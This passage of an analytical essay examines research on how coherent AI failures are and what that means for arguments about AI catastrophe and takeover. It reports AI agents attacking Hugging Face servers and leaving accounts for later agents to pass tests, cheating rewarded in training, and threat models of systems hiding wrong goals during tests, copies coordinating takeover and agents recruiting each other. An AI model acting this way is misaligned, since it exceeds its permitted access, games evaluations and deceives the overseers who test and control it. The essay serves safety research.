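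The reports therefore give strong evidence that agents pursued a passing score by unauthorised means, and weaker evidence that some cared about helping the group. The reports don't show that the agents had a goal they would also pursue in unrelated work. METR's investigation didn't cover whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

Researchers could learn more by repeating the test in a sealed simulation and telling some agents, halfway through, that they have already passed. An agent aiming only for a passing score should then stop attacking. If an agent kept helping the others, the goal of completing its own task could no longer explain its behaviour.

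## What the findings imply for arguments about AI catastrophe

Based on their results, Hägele and colleagues expect future AI systems to cause occasional industrial accidents by behaving unpredictably, but think steady pursuit of a wrong goal is less likely. They conclude that research on reward hacking and goal misspecification has become relatively more important. In the revised blog post, they limit the forecast to goals "that were not trained for", because a system could still coherently pursue a badly chosen goal its developers trained into it.

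The forecast is about the share of failures that are goal-directed, and that share can fall while the danger grows. Suppose an agent fails at 100 of 1,000 one-hour jobs, and in 20 of those failures it was steadily pursuing a wrong goal. It then fails at 500 of 1,000 one-day jobs, 50 of them because it was pursuing a wrong goal. The share of wrong-goal failures has fallen from 20% to 10%, but their number has risen from 20 to 50, and in each one the agent had a day to do damage instead of an hour.

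### Two sources of consistent error

Hägele and colleagues split bias into two parts:

bias = bias_mesa + bias_spec

Bias_mesa is the gap between the model's average behavior and the objective its developers trained it on. ("Mesa" comes from "mesa-optimiser", a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal.) Bias_spec is the gap between that training objective and the one the developers intended.

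Suppose a company wants its customer service agent to give customers the $10 refunds they are owed. It trains the agent on customer ratings, which are highest when the refund is $14. The agent gives $13 on average, with a variance of 4. Bias_spec is 14 − 10 = 4 and bias_mesa is 13 − 14 = −1, so the total bias is 3. The squared error is 9 + 4 = 13, and error-incoherence is 4/13, or 0.31.

A more capable agent learns to give exactly $14 every time. Bias_mesa, variance and error-incoherence are now all 0, but the error has risen to 16 because getting better at what the company trained it to do has made the agent worse at what the company wanted.

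Hägele and colleagues worry about this outcome. If the training objective is poor, they expect bias_spec to dominate the error as models improve, because the other two sources of error shrink towards zero. They believe their tasks had no meaningful misspecification, so their experiments can't measure how much harm a bad objective does. Their case for working on the problem relies on reasoning instead.

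The industrial-accident forecast is therefore most plausible for work with a clear target, such as fixing code that has good tests. It is less plausible for running a business, where developers have no correct answers to check against and may reward profit or customer ratings instead.

The split is also hard to apply outside training. Sohl-Dickstein noted in 2023 that people usually use models where the training objective no longer applies. OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded cheating, which is a fault in the objective. But no training objective covered what the agents should do with another company's servers, so it's unclear which kind of bias the attack on Hugging Face would count as.

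### What each argument requires

People have described several ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, and they don't all require the same kind of coherence:

| Route to catastrophe | Does a run have to keep to one aim? | Do separate runs have to agree? |
|---|---|---|
| One system with a fixed goal | Yes, until it has gained power | Yes, if the plan takes more than one run |
| A system that behaves well during tests | Yes, while hiding the aim | Yes, because one slip could expose it |
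| One purposeful run among very many | Yes | No |
| Many copies acting together | Long enough to do its part | Yes, or they have to recruit each other |
| Competent pursuit of a badly chosen objective | No, small decisions can be enough | Yes, they have to err in the same direction |
| Accidents in systems people depend on | No | Only if the damage requires many failures at once |

Error-incoherence compares the outcomes of separate runs, so it is relevant mainly to the last column. It provides little evidence about a single purposeful run.

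### One system with one fixed goal

The classic argument for AI catastrophe requires the most coherence. Grace explains why a system that always maximises one utility function would be dangerous even if its goal seemed harmless. In Grace's example, one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. They could settle on red cubes, but they become rivals if there isn't enough energy for both projects. A maximiser therefore has a reason to control any resource that could help it.

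Grace points out that no physical system can fully maximise a utility function, because the calculations are intractable. She calls systems that push towards a goal without being maximisers "pseudo-agents", and counts humans among them. A household robot could tidy reliably by following a huge set of fixed reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It wouldn't look for strange new ways to get a tidy house or try to make itself more coherent. Companies might prefer such systems if maximisers cause expensive side effects.

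Some people expect pseudo-agents to turn into maximisers because incoherent preferences can leave an agent worse off. If an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples, it might pay a penny for each swap and end up with the fruit it started with. Writers on AI safety often cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that an agent risks this kind of loss unless it acts as if it were maximising expected utility.

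In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, argues that coherence theorems do not exist. For example, an agent with no preference between a holiday and a pay rise might swap the holiday for the pay rise, then swap the pay rise for a slightly worse holiday. It can avoid this loss by never accepting an option worse than one it has already given up, without deciding how much a holiday is worth. Some readers objected that Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem was too narrow.

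Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a different objection. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs his argument as follows. Any behavior maximises some utility function, but not all behavior is goal-directed, so a system that maximises a utility function doesn't necessarily have a goal in the ordinary sense. The comment accepts this logic but argues that Shah missed an important connection between coherence and goals.

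Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also disagreed with Shah, arguing that coherence arguments still give a reason to expect pressure towards goal-directedness. In her 2022 essay, she added that this pressure is finite, that nobody has measured it, and that nobody knows how much goal-directedness a disaster requires. A system might also repair one inconsistency in its preferences and create another.

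The most reasonable position seems to be that the theorems can't establish that advanced AI will have a fixed goal, but an agent that keeps undermining its own work still has something to gain by stopping. The evidence from language models doesn't settle how strong this incentive is. Larger models had more consistent preferences in *Utility Engineering*, but larger models' errors weren't reliably more consistent in the experiments by Hägele and colleagues.

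An AI may also need less coherence to cause a catastrophe than Sohl-Dickstein assumed. One reader of his 2023 post argued that the US Congress, which his survey had ranked near the bottom for coherence, would still pursue useful intermediate goals if it had the power to achieve almost anything. Another pointed out that people often kill amoebas with bleach, though amoebas are arguably more coherent than people.

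These examples show that a powerful system needn't be supercoherent to do enormous harm. But in each of them the system already has that power. Unless people hand it over, a system would have to gain it against human resistance, which takes sustained effort.

The goal also has to be long-term. As Grace notes, someone who cares only about winning a timed chess game shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to invest in better chess-playing. An agent that wants only to finish today's task has little reason to plan for next year. But a short-term aim can still lead to serious crimes, as the attack on Hugging Face shows.

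### A system that behaves well during tests

*What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes how training could produce a system that seeks influence. Developers search through huge numbers of possible behaviors and keep those that score well. A system that wants influence would also score well, because performing well would help it gain influence. Testing for pleasant behavior would then teach the system to seem pleasant. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems. One reason for hope was that training changes models gradually, so they might learn roughly the right goal before they were sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

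A deceptive system must consistently avoid giving itself away. If it has a 1% chance of doing so in each test, its chance of getting through 300 independent tests without a slip is only about 5%. Erratic behavior would therefore help people most when a system is deceptive. But testers have to recognize the slips, and a small act of sabotage can look like an ordinary mistake.

Johnston and RobertM mainly discuss this scenario. Johnston expected consistent failures from a system whose abilities generalise better than its intended goals. If the goals generalise as well as the abilities, failures in new situations will more often be plain mistakes, which could be random or depend on unimportant details. Inconsistent failures are therefore evidence that the intended goals have generalised too, which is the less frightening possibility.

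RobertM had no firm view on whether bias or variance would fall faster as models improved. He thought a deceptive system could exist either way, because it would seem friendly while being measured. He also hadn't thought non-deceptive kinds of misaligned superintelligence were very likely, so he saw little reason to revise his views. Johnston replied that evidence against abilities developing faster than goals should make misaligned superintelligence in general seem less likely.

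Some invented probabilities show how far each of them is right. The middle column gives the chance that testers would see mostly inconsistent errors in each case:

| | Probability before testing | Chance of inconsistent errors | Probability after seeing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intended goal generalises well | 70% | 80% | 78% |
| The system openly pursues a wrong goal | 20% | 40% | 11% |
| The system hides a wrong goal during tests | 10% | 80% | 11% |

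The total probability of a wrong goal falls from 30% to 22%, as Johnston's argument implies. But the probability of a hidden wrong goal doesn't fall, and it now makes up half of the danger instead of a third. Someone who started out like RobertM, with 29% on a hidden wrong goal and 1% on an open one, would hardly change their mind.

The result depends on the assumption that a deceptive system makes the same sort of mistakes in tests as an honest one. Johnston thinks there are reasons to expect deceptive systems to have low variance, though those reasons may not apply to tests in which the system has nothing to gain. He thinks a well-calibrated account would call the paper "extremely weak evidence" that much more capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming.

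### One purposeful run among very many

A failure can be very rare in each run and still be almost certain to happen. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance per run of competently pursuing a dangerous aim, and a company runs it 100,000 times. If the runs are independent, we would expect about ten dangerous ones. The chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 99.995%

If avoiding the dangerous outcome counts as success, the agent's error-incoherence is 0.9999. A researcher would need about 30,000 runs, rather than 30, for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

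The figure of 0.9999 applies when every task carries the same risk. If the agent instead misbehaved every time on one task in 10,000 and never on the others, it would fail just as often overall, but its error-incoherence would be 0. The company could then find the problem by trying more tasks, whereas repeating the same task would reveal it only if that task were dangerous.

How much harm one run can do depends mostly on what the agent has access to. An agent that can only edit a spreadsheet won't do much damage, but one that can publish software to millions of computers might.

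If an untrained goal would vary between copies, as Sohl-Dickstein argued, the ten dangerous runs would be unlikely to act in concert. Whether they would even run at the same time depends on how long they last. If they started at random times during a year and each lasted a day, the chance that any two would overlap is about 22%. If each lasted a month, some would almost certainly overlap.

They may not need to overlap, though. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left for them. Agents can also recruit others. If each dangerous run persuades *r* other runs to join it on average, and those recruits are equally persuasive, ten dangerous runs lead to a total of:

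10 / (1 − *r*)

That gives 20 runs if *r* is 0.5 and 100 if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the number can keep growing until none are left to recruit. The Hugging Face attack spread like this after one agent found a way in.

Sohl-Dickstein's argument therefore works only if developers keep the runs isolated. Low consistency between isolated runs doesn't show what would happen if the agents could talk to each other, or if one of them could launch copies of itself and give them its notes.

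### Many copies acting together

Copies of a model could also act together without recruiting each other. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* describes an imaginary model called Alex. Its developers deploy large numbers of copies, which transform technology so quickly that people lose track of what the copies are doing. Alex does best by mostly giving people what they want while they are in control, but once their control weakens, it can achieve most possible goals better by taking over.

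This story requires the copies to respond to the same opportunity in the same way. Measuring error-incoherence could in principle reveal this, but only in a test that reproduces the opportunity. A model could fail inconsistently on today's science questions and still behave very consistently when nobody is able to stop it.

A convincing simulation would give better evidence. If copies of a model took over in 5% of simulated runs rather than 95%, we would have less reason to fear a united uprising, though we would still have to worry about the 5%.

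Even if individual copies aren't especially coherent, a group of them that checked each other's work could pursue a shared wrong aim more steadily than any member could alone. Averaging reduces the errors that differ between copies but leaves the shared ones in place.

### Getting what we can measure

In the other half of his essay, Christiano describes a catastrophe with no sudden takeover. AI makes it easier to achieve whatever we can measure, but many things we care about are hard to measure. It is easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to persuade people than to help them find out what is true. Companies and governments come to depend on systems that optimise what can be measured, and people gradually lose their ability to change course, perhaps without ever all agreeing that things have gone wrong.

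This can happen without any single AI system having a long-term plan, if many small decisions lean in the same direction. Suppose an AI adviser makes a million investment recommendations. Each one randomly gains or loses the customer about $100, with an additional average loss of $1 because the adviser's training rewarded it for selling profitable products.

For a single recommendation, bias² is 1 and variance is 10,000, so error-incoherence is 0.9999. Over a million independent recommendations, the random gains and losses largely cancel out. The customers together lose about $1 million, give or take $100,000, and the error-incoherence of that total is 0.01. A researcher who studied individual recommendations would see almost pure noise, even though the total loss is predictable.

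The hot mess findings weaken this argument less than any other that involves a wrong objective. The problem it describes is also close to what Hägele and colleagues recommend working on. Its weak point is the claim that people wouldn't notice and correct the problem in time. Christiano expects people to manage for a while by improving the measures, until the system becomes too complicated for them to reason about.

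### Accidents in systems people depend on

A catastrophe caused by accidents doesn't require any AI to have a goal. The danger depends largely on whether failures happen together. Suppose 1,000 power companies each use an AI agent that has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, about ten agents fail each day, and more than 30 fail on fewer than one day in a million. If all the agents have the same weakness, such as a date they can't process, there might be no failures on most days and 1,000 on one day in a hundred.

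The average number of failures is the same in both cases, and so is each agent's error-incoherence, which is 0.99 when measured over randomly chosen days. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would have to test many agents under the same conditions at the same time. Shared weaknesses are likely if many companies use the same model, and research on correlated errors suggests that using models from different companies wouldn't remove them all.

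Christiano describes a cascade of this kind. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack causes a few automated systems to fail, which creates conditions other systems have never encountered, so they fail too. In his version, influence-seeking systems remain afterward and prevent people from recovering. Without such systems, people would have a better chance of rebuilding, but the accident could still kill a great many people.

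The term "industrial accident" can therefore be misleadingly mild. In 2023, Sohl-Dickstein listed several other threats to humanity that seemed at least as plausible to him as a misaligned superintelligence. They included a world war fought with AI weapons and terrorists using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, and none of them requires an AI with its own goal.

### Capability multiplied by coherence

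More capable systems could become more dangerous even if they also became less coherent. In Sohl-Dickstein's rough formula, effectiveness is capability multiplied by the share of it that is applied coherently. If capability doubles with every generation of models, effectiveness rises unless the coherent share falls by at least half each time. A share that started at 60% would have to fall below 2% after five generations just to keep effectiveness from rising above its original level.

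One reader of the 2023 post argued that the classic arguments still hold if we replace "intelligence" with intelligence multiplied by coherence. AIs with little coherence would struggle both to take over the world and to compete with more coherent products. AI companies have little reason to release a new model that is no more effective than the old one.

Multiplication is a reasonable model for work that divides into separate pieces, since an agent that wastes 80% of its time can still answer 20% of the emails. It is a poor model for a plan in which every step depends on the one before. An agent with a 5% chance of abandoning such a plan at each of 100 steps will finish only 0.6% of the time, however capable it is. Unless the agent can resume where it left off, a small loss of coherence reduces the chance of success far more than the formula predicts.

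Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three reasons. More capable models are more likely to develop seriously wrong goals without anyone noticing, partly because they can reason in ways that people can't read. Companies will use these models more widely, with more access and less supervision. The models will also be better at gaining power or evading control. More access would make accidents worse too, even if no model had a wrong goal.

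The post also gives rough guesses of the risk if developers made no special effort to prevent the problem. AIs that tripled the speed of AI research would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. The figure rises to 5% for AIs that made the research ten times faster, and to about 25% for AIs that could fully automate it. Even if these very uncertain numbers are far too high, they illustrate how quickly risk could grow with capability.

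Erratic behavior is not an automatic reason to lower such estimates, because some measures of capability already account for it. METR's time horizons, for example, depend on how often agents complete tasks, so an agent that loses track of what it is doing gets a lower score.

### Whether useful agents have to be coherent

Several critics of the 2026 paper argued that companies are deliberately building coherent AI. An agent that solves new problems has to connect many steps of reasoning, and one that runs a long project has to remember what the project is for. One commenter added that a data centre full of AI geniuses would do little useful work unless they could pursue complex, long-term goals together.

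Sohl-Dickstein agreed that smarter models will act more like optimisers of the outcomes they were trained to achieve. He asked what their remaining failures would look like, and treated this as a separate question from how far companies reduce the total error.

He is right that the two are separate. But the successful runs still matter, because an agent that completes a job of several hundred steps has shown that it can keep to an aim for that long. If it ever adopts a wrong aim, it can use the same ability to pursue it. Suppose developers greatly reduce the number of breakdowns but not the number of runs with a wrong aim:

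| Results of 1,000 runs of one task | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 790 | 985 |
| Runs in which the agent breaks down | 200 | 5 |
| Runs in which it pursues a wrong aim | 10 | 10 |
| Share of failures with a wrong aim | 5% | 67% |
| Error-incoherence (pass/fail) | 0.79 | 0.985 |

Most of the newer agent's failures are purposeful, yet its error-incoherence has gone up. Someone relying on that measure would conclude that its failures had become more like accidents.

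The disagreement therefore depends on whether training removes wrong aims as quickly as it removes breakdowns. It may if both lower the agent's score. But when an agent cheats and the grader doesn't notice, training rewards the cheating, while a breakdown still lowers its score. Companies are then unintentionally pushing the mix of failures toward wrong aims. This is a good reason to follow Hägele and colleagues' advice to work on reward hacking, but it also makes their forecast of mostly accidental failures less likely to come true.
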